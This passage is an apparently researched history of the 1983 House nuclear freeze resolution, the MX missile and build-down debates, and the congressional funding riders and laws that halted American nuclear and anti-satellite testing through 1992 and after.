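Other provisions did not exempt particular weapons but made an agreement harder to reach. The opening words made the whole list of objectives subject to "maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities". This was no obstacle for sponsors who believed that the two sides were already equal. But Reagan believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and an administration that shared his view could have argued that the United States had to catch up before it could accept a freeze. The phrase left room to reopen the argument about whether the freeze should come first, which the sponsors thought they had won.

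The President also had to take steps to ensure that any agreement was verifiable, with measures to complement "National Technical Means", the satellites and other equipment each country used to monitor the other from outside its territory. This suggested on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had often resisted. Any agreement also had to provide for full compliance by all parties with their existing treaties, so an unresolved accusation that the Soviet Union had broken an older treaty could have become a reason to delay the freeze.

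The House added a provision to H.J.Res. 13 that prohibited any action to disarm, reduce or limit American forces except under the President's treaty-making power or by legislation. Washington and Moscow can start a pause without a treaty or legislation, as they did with nuclear tests in 1958. If the resolution had become law, the provision would apparently have blocked a freeze that began the same way, with each government announcing that it would stop as long as the other did.

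Some clauses allowed for alternatives to a freeze. According to Voteview, the resolution was not to prevent the United States from taking advantage of concurrent and complementary arms control proposals. It also suggested that congressional committees study a mutual "build-down", in which each side could deploy new warheads if it destroyed a larger number of old ones. This is almost the reverse of a freeze, because it reduces the total while permitting modernization. In March the House had refused by six votes to let Reagan choose reductions instead of a freeze. The final text kept the freeze as the declared objective but left him free to pursue other proposals alongside it.

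### Was the resolution binding?

H.J.Res. 13 was a joint resolution and could have become law, but most of its provisions on the freeze concerned only what the talks "should" do. Voteview's summary uses stronger verbs mainly for the conditions, where the House "directs" the President to ensure verification and "prohibits" limits on American forces without a treaty or legislation. The resolution also stated that it did not supersede the President's treaty-making powers.

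Members spent much of the debate on whether the resolution was binding. *The nuclear freeze resolution*, Mackay's report for the magazine Illinois Issues, describes how Henry Hyde, the Illinois Republican who led the opposition, accused Zablocki of standing on two stools that were moving apart, one marked "binding" and the other "not binding". One of Hyde's colleagues wondered whether sponsors meant the resolution to be semi-binding, or binding only in certain circumstances. Hyde replied that this would be an oxymoron.

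Bob Michel, the Republican leader, made the same complaint with less sympathy for the sponsors. He said they had arrived on the first day expecting only to explain how deeply they hated nuclear war, and thirteen hours later were "totally confused as to what their own resolution meant". He compared the resolution to "50 pounds of jello".

Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, gave the clearest answer from the sponsors' side. He called the resolution "basically a message to the president" and wanted the House to send it and move on to other business. Rahall had spoken of congressional "guidelines" for the talks. Michael Barnes, another Democrat, said the resolution expressed concern about a "headlong race toward destruction". These descriptions fit the wording on the freeze well enough, but not the provisions that directed or prohibited something. They also made it harder for supporters to claim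 that passage would stop the arms race.

Opponents had a similar difficulty, because they claimed the resolution would tie the President's hands in Geneva, which a non-binding message could not legally do. Mackay thought its non-binding status raised doubts about why Democrats had pushed so hard for it and why Republicans had fought it so fiercely. Both sides probably cared about how the message would be received. Reagan said in March that approval would make progress on arms control difficult, if not impossible. If the House endorsed a freeze, the Soviet government might well wait for one instead of accepting his terms.

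Few members expected the resolution to become law. In March only 34 of the 100 senators supported it, and Reagan was expected to veto it if it reached him. Sponsors could therefore accept another exemption with no practical effect on any missile. This also made them more likely to accept wording that would cause trouble if a later Congress used the text as the model for a binding freeze.

### Passage and Reagan's response

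The House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 to 149, after 42 hours of debate over six days. O'Neill called the episode "a unique instance in the history of arms control", according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. The 129-vote margin was wider than the 50 to 100 votes he had predicted in April, but the 278 votes in favor were seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The Levitas amendment probably helped the resolution pass by a wider margin. The amendment drew 203 votes against, and at most another 11 members missed that vote, so at least 64 of the 278 members who passed the resolution had already voted for the amendment. Some of them would no doubt have voted for a freeze anyway. Others could tell constituents that they had voted for a freeze and the White House that they had tied it to reductions.

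The people who had fought hardest for the amendments still opposed the final text. Illinois Republicans, including Hyde and Michel, voted against it, as did one Illinois Democrat, William Lipinski. Michel nevertheless considered the result a success, declaring that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Democrats called passage a victory. Mackay judged that the sponsors had wanted a clear repudiation of Reagan's arms policy, but that the modified text neither endorsed nor totally repudiated it.

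The American Catholic bishops had faced a similar choice of words the day before. The Reagan administration had urged them to seek a "curb" on the arms race in their pastoral letter, but they voted 238 to 9 to call for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, NZPA-Reuter reported. The bishops could keep the stronger word without agreeing on treaty terms, replacement rules or the fate of particular missiles. They also had less power than the House to make a halt happen.

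Reagan responded on 5 May in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). He called an immediate freeze "superficially appealing" but "fundamentally flawed", and said it could lock the United States into inferiority and disrupt the Geneva talks. He welcomed the amendments, especially the Levitas amendment, because it recognised the importance of reductions. But he found the rest of the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent. He said it called for a freeze while also insisting on equivalence and a stable balance, which an immediate freeze would prevent the United States from maintaining. He concluded that he could not responsibly support the text, though it was "greatly improved".

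His charge of inconsistency holds only if the Soviet Union was ahead, or would have pulled ahead under a freeze. If the two sides were equal, as the sponsors maintained, a freeze would have preserved the balance. But the text did contradict itself, regardless of Soviet strength. It opened by calling for equal nuclear capabilities, while a later provision, in Voteview's summary, supported a research and development programme to assure American "nuclear deterrent superiority".

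The changes brought the resolution closer to Reagan's position on nearly every point except the order of steps. He could modernize until a treaty was ratified, deploy the missiles in Europe and pursue his own proposals in Geneva, and a freeze would end if reductions did not follow. The concessions may have gained votes in the House, but Reagan still rejected the resolution, which needed his signature to become law. He predicted that doubts about a freeze would grow if the debate moved to the Senate. In October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table a freeze amendment by Edward Kennedy, as Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* records.

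## What the amended freeze resolution achieved

On 24 May 1983, twenty days after passing H.J.Res. 13, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The Senate agreed the next day, 59 to 39 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*). The MX was one of the weapons the freeze movement had most wanted to stop.

At least 82 members must have voted for both measures, since the House has 435 seats, 278 members had voted for the freeze, and 239 then voted for the MX money. The overlap was larger unless every member who had not backed the freeze voted for the missile. The resolution's modernization exemption let members support both without contradicting themselves.

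The previous House had done the opposite. In August 1982 it voted to put reductions before a freeze, but on 7 December it voted 245 to 176 to delete $988 million for the MX, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*. The cut did not affect research money. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called the vote the first time in memory that either house had voted against a nuclear weapon.

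| Date | Question before the House | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | Put reductions before a freeze | Yes, 204–202 |
| 7 December 1982 | Delete $988 million for building the MX | Yes, 245–176 |
| 4 May 1983 | Pass a freeze-first resolution | Yes, 278–149 |
| 24 May 1983 | Release money for the MX | Yes, 239–186 |
| 20 July 1983 | Strike $2.6 billion for the first 27 MX missiles | No, 207–220 |
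| March 1985 | Release $1.5 billion for 21 more | Yes, 219–213, then 217–210 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reported that opponents of the MX missile were encouraged by the narrower margin in July. But Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, had warned in May that Congress had never permanently cancelled a strategic weapon that had got this far. After two more House votes, the MX was in production, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984).

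By 1985 supporters of the MX missile were using arms control to argue for it. Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213* reported their claim that refusing the money would weaken American negotiators at talks that had opened two weeks earlier. After the last vote, opponents predicted that the programme had peaked, according to Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985). They were right, as the United States deployed only 50 of the missiles.

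H.J.Res. 13 did not itself stop any weapon. In an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, David Cortright, a scholar and longtime disarmament advocate, credits a separate campaign against the MX with cutting that programme from 200 missiles to 50. Reagan had already halved the planned number in 1981.

### The build-down

While the House debated the freeze, a group of senators promoted the build-down, which would require a country to retire more old warheads than it added new ones. Its leading sponsors were William Cohen, a Maine Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat. On 4 October 1983, Reagan added a version to the American position in the START talks. Alan Cranston said in the Congressional Record (1983) that it would require each side to retire up to two old warheads for each new one.

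If the ratio were two to one, the United States would have to retire 420 older warheads, the number carried by 140 Minuteman III missiles, to deploy 21 MX missiles with ten warheads each. The American total would fall by 210 warheads, but the new missiles would be in service. Under a freeze, the total would stay the same and the United States could not deploy the MX.

Cohen wanted to reconcile cuts in warheads with the need to replace ageing bombers, missiles and submarines. Slade Gorton, a Washington Republican, argued that having to retire existing warheads for each new one would encourage both sides to give up the weapons most vulnerable to a first strike. Cranston replied that this reasoning did not apply to the MX, which was no more likely to survive an attack than the missiles it would replace. The Pentagon planned to put it in existing Minuteman silos.

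The build-down would also have reduced arsenals only as fast as the two sides built new weapons. If they retired two weapons for each new one, cutting the roughly 20,000 strategic weapons in the two arsenals to 15,000 would have meant deploying 5,000 and retiring 10,000. Cranston thought significant reductions could take decades. Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican who also opposed the freeze, objected that the Soviet Union would not have to retire anything until it chose to deploy something new.

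The build-down still appealed to some people who had supported a freeze. Edmund Muskie, a former Secretary of State and an early freeze advocate, endorsed it in the Washington Post in March 1983. Cohen also quoted a New York Times editorial that counted a dozen or more pro-freeze senators among the build-down's supporters. These senators could support both, but senators who were unsure about a freeze could now vote against it and still say they had backed an arms control plan.

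### The Senate vote

In September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 10 to 7 against a motion to recommend Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield's freeze resolution. It then sent the resolution to the floor with an unfavourable recommendation so that every senator could vote on it. Kennedy and Hatfield brought the freeze to a vote in the Senate on 31 October by attaching it to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The government's borrowing authority was due to expire at midnight.

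The timing was also poor because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. The historian Henry Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on records in the Reagan Library, that the attack increased distrust of Moscow and weakened support for a freeze.

Dole complained that the amendment had as little to do with the debt ceiling "as anything I can think of". Kennedy answered that a freeze would save $100 billion over five years. After less than two hours of further debate, the Senate tabled the amendment 58 to 40. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* attributes the motion to Dole.

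Most of the opposing speeches attacked the freeze itself, though some senators may have voted to table only because they objected to the choice of bill. Forty senators voted against tabling, six more than had supported a freeze in March but ten short of a majority of those voting.

David Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, found the choice hard but said he would vote against the freeze. He doubted a purely symbolic freeze was worth much, since the House had endorsed one and then "promptly turned around" and voted for the MX. If senators took the freeze seriously, it would also block changes he thought would make war less likely, such as replacing multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones.

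### Did the campaign change the American bargaining position?

Durenberger nevertheless said he had "no doubt" that the freeze campaign was the major force behind Reagan's recent shift to a more flexible position in START. Cohen read aloud a New Republic article that credited popular pressure with pushing the administration into strategic talks, and said he agreed. Neither man had a reason to exaggerate the movement's success, although praising what it had already achieved was also a polite way to argue that the Senate did not need to pass anything.

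Jake Garn, a Utah Republican who strongly opposed the freeze, gave the most specific account of what had changed. In START, the United States had modified its demands on heavy Soviet missiles, dropped a plan to negotiate in two phases and added a version of the build-down. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, it had moved away from insisting on zero missiles for both sides. Garn said these changes accommodated objections from members of Congress and Soviet negotiators, and he feared Washington was becoming "too flexible".

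The American position clearly changed, but the freeze was only one source of pressure. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat and freeze supporter, wrote that Cohen, Nunn and a presidential commission on strategic weapons were also pressing Reagan. Leahy suspected that the President was being flexible more to win votes for the MX. If so, Congress had more influence in 1983 through its control of funding than through its non-binding resolution. None of the changes Garn listed moved the United States towards freezing weapons before reducing them, because Reagan still wanted reductions and new weapons together.

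The movement also cannot take credit for the START talks, which the administration announced in autumn 1981, before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their first resolution. The movement may have affected the talks' timing, though. Cranston said Reagan took 18 months to offer even an outline of a position. The talks opened 17 days after nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York's Central Park.

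Maar's documents show that the White House took this pressure seriously. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding freeze supporters because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. He proposed countering them through the media. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration could not co-opt much of the movement without adopting "freeze language". The Jackson-Warner resolution, which promised a freeze after reductions, fitted his advice.

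These memos are good evidence that the movement changed how Reagan's staff talked about nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that it changed what American negotiators would accept. The memos Maar quotes deal with speeches, the media and political allies, and none sets a negotiating term.

### The dispute over the 1987 and 1991 treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The START treaty followed in 1991. Both treaties came years after the freeze movement had faded, so any influence it had on them would have been indirect.

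Cortright argues that public pressure created the political conditions for the negotiations. He points out that Reagan moderated his language before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Maar likewise cites a 1984 speech in which Reagan imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple comparing notes about their children. Wittner's history, *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, also supports the argument that public pressure had an influence, drawing on antinuclear protest in many countries over a longer period.

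Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race*, a blog post by the sociologist David Meyer, traces the freeze movement's influence through elections. Meyer, whose first book was about the movement, writes that the freeze figured in the Democrats' gains in 1982 and that Reagan ran for re-election as a "born-again arms controller", but also that Gorbachev made the agreements possible. The order of events supports this last point, since Reagan softened his language in 1984 but the two governments signed no treaty until Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years.

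Some historians give more weight to Reagan's own beliefs. Paul Lettow, for one, describes him as on a quest to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that this neglects domestic politics, and cites the biographer Lou Cannon's view that Reagan was more a performer than a policymaker in nuclear diplomacy. Reagan could have hated nuclear weapons all along and still needed political pressure to act on that belief.

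Supporters of the build-up credit the American missiles in Europe with bringing about the INF Treaty. During the Senate debate, Cohen read from an Economist article predicting that Moscow might walk out of the Geneva talks once the missiles arrived and wait for a "more malleable president". The article expected the Soviet government to negotiate seriously eventually if Western Europe stood firm. The missiles began arriving in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. New talks opened in March 1985, and the INF Treaty was signed in 1987.

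The terms of that treaty also support this explanation. They were close to the "zero option" Reagan had proposed in 1981, under which NATO would not deploy its new missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated its own. Many observers had dismissed that offer as a stalling tactic. Cohen calculated that a freeze in October 1983 would have left 360 Soviet SS-20 missiles in place against none on the American side. Moscow would have had much less reason to give them up.

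But the build-up does not explain why the Soviet Union conceded this time instead of building more weapons of its own, as it usually had. George Mitchell, the Maine Democrat, reminded the Senate that the United States had developed missiles with separately targeted warheads by 1970 and the Soviet Union had matched them by 1975. A different Soviet leader might have done the same in 1985. The new talks opened in the month Gorbachev took power, so the effects of the missiles and the new leadership are hard to separate.

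In the best-supported explanation, protest made arms control politically useful to Reagan, the missiles gave American negotiators something to trade in the INF talks, and Gorbachev was willing to make the trade. H.J.Res. 13 probably added very little to what the movement had already done. Cranston had insisted that the two countries must stop building weapons before they could reduce them, but they reached both treaties without a freeze and kept deploying new weapons for years in the meantime.

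### Public expectations

Most people who had an opinion on a freeze had formed it before the House voted in 1983, so the resolution did not create public support for one. Maar cites a Newsweek poll from March 1982 in which 60 per cent favoured a freeze, though 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign. According to Cortright, more than 18 million people voted on freeze proposals that year, and 60 per cent voted yes.

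The campaign did change what voters expected of a president. Leahy wrote that it had made arms control efforts "politically indispensable" for an otherwise hostile administration. But Reagan could meet that expectation without stopping any weapons. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller recommended missile defence to him as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Maar argues that Reagan's missile defence programme took the moral high ground from the movement by promising protection from nuclear war. If he is right, the campaign also helped Reagan's allies win support for a new weapons programme.

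The White House used the same approach in November 1983, when nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan's staff did not dispute the film's picture of nuclear war. David Gergen, his communications director, proposed focusing the discussion on how to prevent such a war and presenting Reagan's policies as the answer.

Howard Lisnoff, a former freeze campaigner writing in CounterPunch, argues that the movement was futile because it "made no demands on power". He recalls a worker at a nuclear submarine yard happily signing his petition because it "meant absolutely nothing". Some House members voted for both the freeze and the MX, which supports his point that a signature or vote committed people to very little.

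The White House memos show that Lisnoff overstates his case when he says Reagan "completely ignored the Freeze". He also cites today's arms build-up and abandoned treaties as proof of failure, but these show only that gains from the 1980s did not last. Maar blames the movement's defeat partly on its popularity, because politicians could endorse the idea while weakening the text and funding the missiles. The movement's political arm failed to defeat Reagan in 1984, and the campaign later merged with SANE, an older disarmament group. Activists who went on to oppose nuclear testing asked Congress to stop funding the tests, which it did in 1992.

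## Pauses written into spending laws: nuclear and anti-satellite tests

Congress stopped American nuclear testing in 1992 by putting conditions on its funding. The nuclear powers had stopped once before, from 1958 to 1961, without a law or treaty requiring it. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

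The year ended without a treaty, and in December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the most powerful explosion ever set off, and the United States resumed two weeks later. The halt had lasted almost three years, and ending it required no legislative vote because no legislature had voted for it.

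### How a funding rider stops a test

In the United States, only the federal government tests nuclear weapons, and it can do so only with money from Congress. Officials who knowingly spend money in ways the law forbids can face criminal penalties. If Congress bars the use of a year's money for nuclear tests, testing has to stop as soon as the law takes effect, without a treaty, an inspector or a new agency.

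A President who dislikes a rider cannot strike out only that provision. To block it, he has to veto the whole bill, including spending he wants, and a simple majority in each house is enough to force that choice. A separate law against testing would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto. The House never came close to that on nuclear tests. It voted for a halt by 234 to 155 in 1986 and by 237 to 167 in 1992, which was 26 and 33 votes short of two-thirds of those voting.

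Most riders expire with the fiscal year on 30 September, so their sponsors have to win the vote again every year. The President can also pressure Congress in return, because a stalemate over spending can close government offices and voters may blame Congress.

### The 1986 test moratorium and the Reykjavik summit

In February 1986 the House passed a non-binding resolution calling for the Senate to approve two 1970s treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and for new talks on a complete test ban. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests the previous summer. In a letter published by the Reagan Library (1986), President Reagan objected that the resolution asked for ratification without the verification improvements he wanted. On 7 August the Senate adopted its own non-binding call for a test ban, by 64 to 35.

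The next day the House voted 234 to 155 for a binding halt. The League of Conservation Voters' *1986 Scorecard Vote* (1986), an environmental group's record of how members voted, explains that the House acted once it was clear that Reagan would not respond to the resolutions. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986) reported that neither chamber had approved a binding test ban before. Two hundred Democrats voted for it, so 34 Republicans must have joined them.

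Les Aspin's amendment to the annual defence bill would have barred American tests above one kiloton from 1 January 1987, provided the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted monitoring equipment at its test sites. The President could ignore the halt if he certified that Moscow had refused any of these terms. The League described a halt of nine months, while Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* records one year. The figures probably differ because a halt beginning in January would have run for nine months before the fiscal year ended.

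Aspin presented the amendment as a test of Soviet sincerity, saying "Let's call the cards on them." Richard Gephardt, a Missouri Democrat, argued that a halt would favour the United States because its weapons were already more accurate. The administration wanted to keep testing partly for the X-ray laser, a proposed missile defence weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, called the amendment the first part of a strategy to cripple the President's conduct of arms control.

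The House also attached its arms control demands to a bill that would fund the government for the rest of the fiscal year. Reagan then agreed to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik. He said the defence bill "must not tie my hands in these crucial discussions", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported on 3 October. A week later, on the eve of the summit, House Democrats gave way because they feared that Reagan would blame them if the summit failed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Democrats Give In to Reagan on Arms Control*.

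In return for dropping the test halt, they received two promises from Reagan, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library. First, he would ask the Senate to approve the two older treaties as a first order of business in the new Congress. If Moscow had not agreed to better verification by then, he would add a reservation to keep the treaties from taking effect until it did. Second, once the Senate had approved the treaties and his verification concerns had been satisfied, he would propose talks on "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing". Those talks would be tied to a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

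The House had proposed to stop tests within twelve weeks. Reagan's first promise stopped no tests, because both governments had already pledged to respect the 150-kiloton limit. His second set several conditions for starting negotiations, and any limit would come only after those negotiations. Even the Senate's non-binding text had asked for immediate talks on a test ban, and the Los Angeles Times judged that Reagan had accepted "something less" than that. The House also agreed to replace a clause requiring him to keep observing the unratified SALT II treaty with a sense-of-Congress provision. He exceeded the treaty's limits before the end of the year.

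Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, thought his side might have won on SALT II without the summit. Sam Nunn, who had designed the agreement, called it a victory for the American people. Reagan kept the first promise in January 1987, when he asked the Senate to consider the treaties (Reagan Library, 1987). They entered into force in December 1990, nearly two years after he left office. In August 1992 senators were still asking for a schedule to resume the testing talks.

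The Soviet government had threatened to end its own moratorium after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested in early February, and the House Democratic caucus unanimously condemned the test, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Democratic Caucus Condemns U.S. Nuclear Test*. The Soviet Union resumed testing that month after a pause of about 18 months. Without the delay, a binding American halt from 1 January might have kept both sides from testing for most of that year, although Moscow would first have had to accept the House's terms for verification.

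The House passed the halt again in 1987, once by 234 to 187, and in 1988 by 214 to 186 (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The margin had shrunk from 79 votes in 1986 to 28, and no version became law.

### The anti-satellite test ban

The October 1986 agreement did keep one binding ban, on testing weapons against satellites. In September 1985 an American fighter had launched a missile that destroyed an old satellite in orbit. The Soviet Union had announced in 1983 that it would stop testing its own anti-satellite system, and the House wanted the United States to refrain from testing for as long as the Soviet Union did. The Senate repeatedly voted against this, but a House-Senate conference committee accepted it in 1985.

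The ban covered tests against objects in space, so the Air Force could still launch the missile. It did so twice, in August and September 1986, aiming at the heat of stars. The ban was due to expire on 30 September. The Senate voted 55 to 43 in August against extending it, but the October agreement continued it.

Reagan may have given way here because the ban affected a single missile, whereas a halt to nuclear tests would have interrupted work on every new warhead. House negotiators were also asking him only to continue a restriction already in force. The Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reports that in 1987 George Brown, a California Democrat who supported the ban, also argued that the Soviet system was crude and that new tests would give Moscow the chance to improve it. By the time the Air Force cancelled its missile in 1988, the ban had survived several Senate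 votes against it, each time because the House insisted on it in a larger bill.

### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell law of 1992

Gorbachev announced a new Soviet test moratorium in October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union dissolved. France also suspended its tests for a year. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that only the United States, Britain and China were still testing, and that the administration of George H. W. Bush opposed any reduction.

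On 4 June 1992 the House adopted an amendment by Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, that called for a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests unless the President certified that a former Soviet republic had tested. The League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992) records that it passed by 237 to 167. The House then put a similar halt into the energy and water spending bill, which paid for the tests.

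The Senate Appropriations Committee rewrote the halt to allow any test that the President certified as necessary for the safety of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Record, Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat managing the bill, told the Senate that the government planned four or perhaps five tests that year and that all but one were for safety. On his figures, the committee's moratorium would have prevented only one test.

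On 3 August Mark Hatfield, the Oregon Republican who had co-sponsored the 1982 freeze resolution, offered a replacement with James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader.

| Text in 1992 | Tests stopped | Tests allowed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetski amendment to the defence bill, 4 June | All, for one year | None | After a year, or sooner if the President certified a test by a former Soviet republic |
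| House energy and water bill | All, for the year | None | With the year's funding, or if the former Soviet Union tested |
| Senate committee version | Tests for purposes other than safety | Any the President certified for safety | With the funds in that act |
| Hatfield amendment as offered, 3 August | All until 1 July 1993 | Up to 15 by 30 September 1996 | None: no underground tests after that date |
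| Law as signed, 2 October | All until 1 July 1993 | Up to 15 by 30 September 1996 | Tests prohibited after that date unless a foreign state tested |

Hatfield accepted much of the case for safety tests. Johnston had put into the record a list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. None had caused a nuclear explosion, but two had scattered nuclear material widely. Johnston wanted warheads with explosives that were harder to set off by accident and plutonium cores that could withstand a fire. The League of Conservation Voters, which supported the amendment, replied in *Nuclear Testing Ban* that plutonium scattered in a weapons accident was one of the least likely ways for the public to be exposed.

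Under the amendment, the government could test only warheads fitted with a modern safety feature, with two exceptions in each reporting period. It could carry out one reliability test if the President certified that the test was vital to national security and Congress did not pass a resolution against it within 60 days. The amendment also allowed one British test, which counted towards the American total.

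The limit was five tests in each of three periods, or 15 in total. This was close to the pace the government already planned, so the cap alone would have restricted the weapons laboratories little. The rules on what the tests could be for, and the steps the President had to take before any test, restricted them more. Each year he had to send Congress a report with a schedule for resuming talks with Russia and a plan for a worldwide test ban by 30 September 1996. He then had to wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution blocking the tests.

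Hatfield also changed how long the restrictions would last. The committee's version applied only to "funds made available in this act" and would have expired with them. Hatfield's began with "Hereafter" and covered money from any act in any fiscal year. The clause on testing after September 1996 was a direct prohibition with no mention of money, so it would not lapse with the annual budget even though it was in a spending law.

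Hatfield's version of 3 August had no clause allowing tests if a foreign state tested. The law enacted two months later did, and its clause was broader than the House's because it covered any country. But the clause applied only to foreign tests after 30 September 1996, so a Chinese explosion in 1993 could not release the United States from the 15-test limit.

Bush signed the bill on 2 October, a month before the election he lost. He had opposed the testing restriction, but a veto would have blocked everything else in the bill. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) also directed the Army's engineers to spend $3.5 million preparing a project in New Jersey's Raritan River basin, and it funded a large particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The United States had conducted its most recent nuclear test, Divider, nine days before he signed.

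The House's halt was stricter at first because it allowed no tests, but supporters would have had to renew it after a year. The compromise allowed some tests in the short term in exchange for a prohibition that needed no renewal. It also required the President to take the first step if he wanted to test.

### Clinton's extensions and the test ban treaty

The nine-month halt ended on 1 July 1993. Two days later President Clinton said he would extend it until September 1994 as long as no other country tested. China tested that October. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Medalia 2006), shows that Clinton extended the moratorium anyway, first through September 1995 and then until a test ban treaty entered into force, assuming that countries signed one by 30 September 1996. China had tested three times before that last extension. Clinton's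 condition left him free to resume testing, but he carried out none of the 15 tests.

Senators still disagreed about what counted as a test. In August 1995 Exon tried to delete $50 million for hydronuclear experiments, which produce an extremely low nuclear yield, and the Senate tabled his amendment by 56 to 44. A week later Clinton decided to seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. France, which had announced a final series of tests that summer, also endorsed a ban at any yield.

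The other attempt to loosen the law came in June 1996, when Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed allowing tests after 30 September under certain conditions if the Senate had not approved a treaty. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (available from govinfo), the administration said the amendment "could not come at a worse time". Negotiators in Geneva were a week from their deadline, and China had said it would join the moratorium that September. The Senate killed the amendment by voting 53 to 45 to table it.

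India blocked the treaty in Geneva in August, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 to 3 on 10 September. Clinton signed it on 24 September. The 1992 law had required him to plan for a worldwide ban by 30 September. It is hard to know how much the American deadline hurried other governments, since the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had separately called for a test ban by the end of 1996.

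### The legal ban ends and the halt continues

The prohibition on American underground nuclear tests took effect after 30 September 1996 and lasted less than two years. Under the original wording, recorded in *50 U.S.C. § 2530*, if a foreign state tested after that date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". India announced three nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, and Pakistan announced six later that month. These tests met the condition, which did not require the President to certify anything.

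The clause did not say who would decide whether a disputed test had taken place, or how. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had set off a nuclear explosion, which would also have lifted the prohibition. The administration had dropped the claim by November.

The treaty could not replace the law because the Senate rejected it. Clinton submitted it in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, gave priority to other agreements. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to him asking for hearings. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then offered a quick vote. Clinton asked Lott on 11 October to postpone it, but the Senate voted on 13 October. The treaty received 48 votes for and 51 against, with one senator voting present, short of the two-thirds it needed.

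After India's tests in 1998 ended the 1992 prohibition, no treaty in force barred the United States from testing underground, but it still did not test. In 2003 Congress moved the old clause into the part of the US Code on nuclear weapons.

The halt probably lasted mainly because the government's scientists had found ways to manage without explosions. The Energy Department began subcritical experiments in Nevada in 1997 and had carried out 23 by August 2006. These experiments use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. In December 1998 the secretaries of defence and energy certified that the stockpile had no problems "that require underground testing at this time", so a president who wanted to test would have had to explain why the laboratories were wrong.

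Congress also funded the upkeep of the Nevada site and the ability to resume underground tests. OpenJurist's *50 USC 2531* records $211 million for this in the 1994 fiscal year. In 2003 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a defence bill that called for the government to be ready to test within 18 months of a decision to do so. Supporters of testing could accept a halt more easily because they knew it could end, while opponents could accept the spending because no nuclear tests were taking place.

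The 1992 law mattered most in starting the halt. Without it, testing would probably have continued into 1993, since Johnston expected four or five tests a year and Bush opposed any reduction. Clinton supported a test ban and might have stopped testing on his own, but the law had already stopped it when he took office. By the time the law's prohibition ended in 1998, the laboratories had gone almost six years without a test, and presidents then continued the halt by choice.

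### Trump's order to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Defense Department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department conducts nuclear tests, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Gephardt had made much the same point in 1986.

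Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis. This did not mean huge explosions in the atmosphere, he said, according to the Russian state media report *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (Sputnik, 2026). He also alleged that China had carried out a small underground explosion in June 2020. The head of the test ban treaty's organisation replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Slovenian news report *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026).

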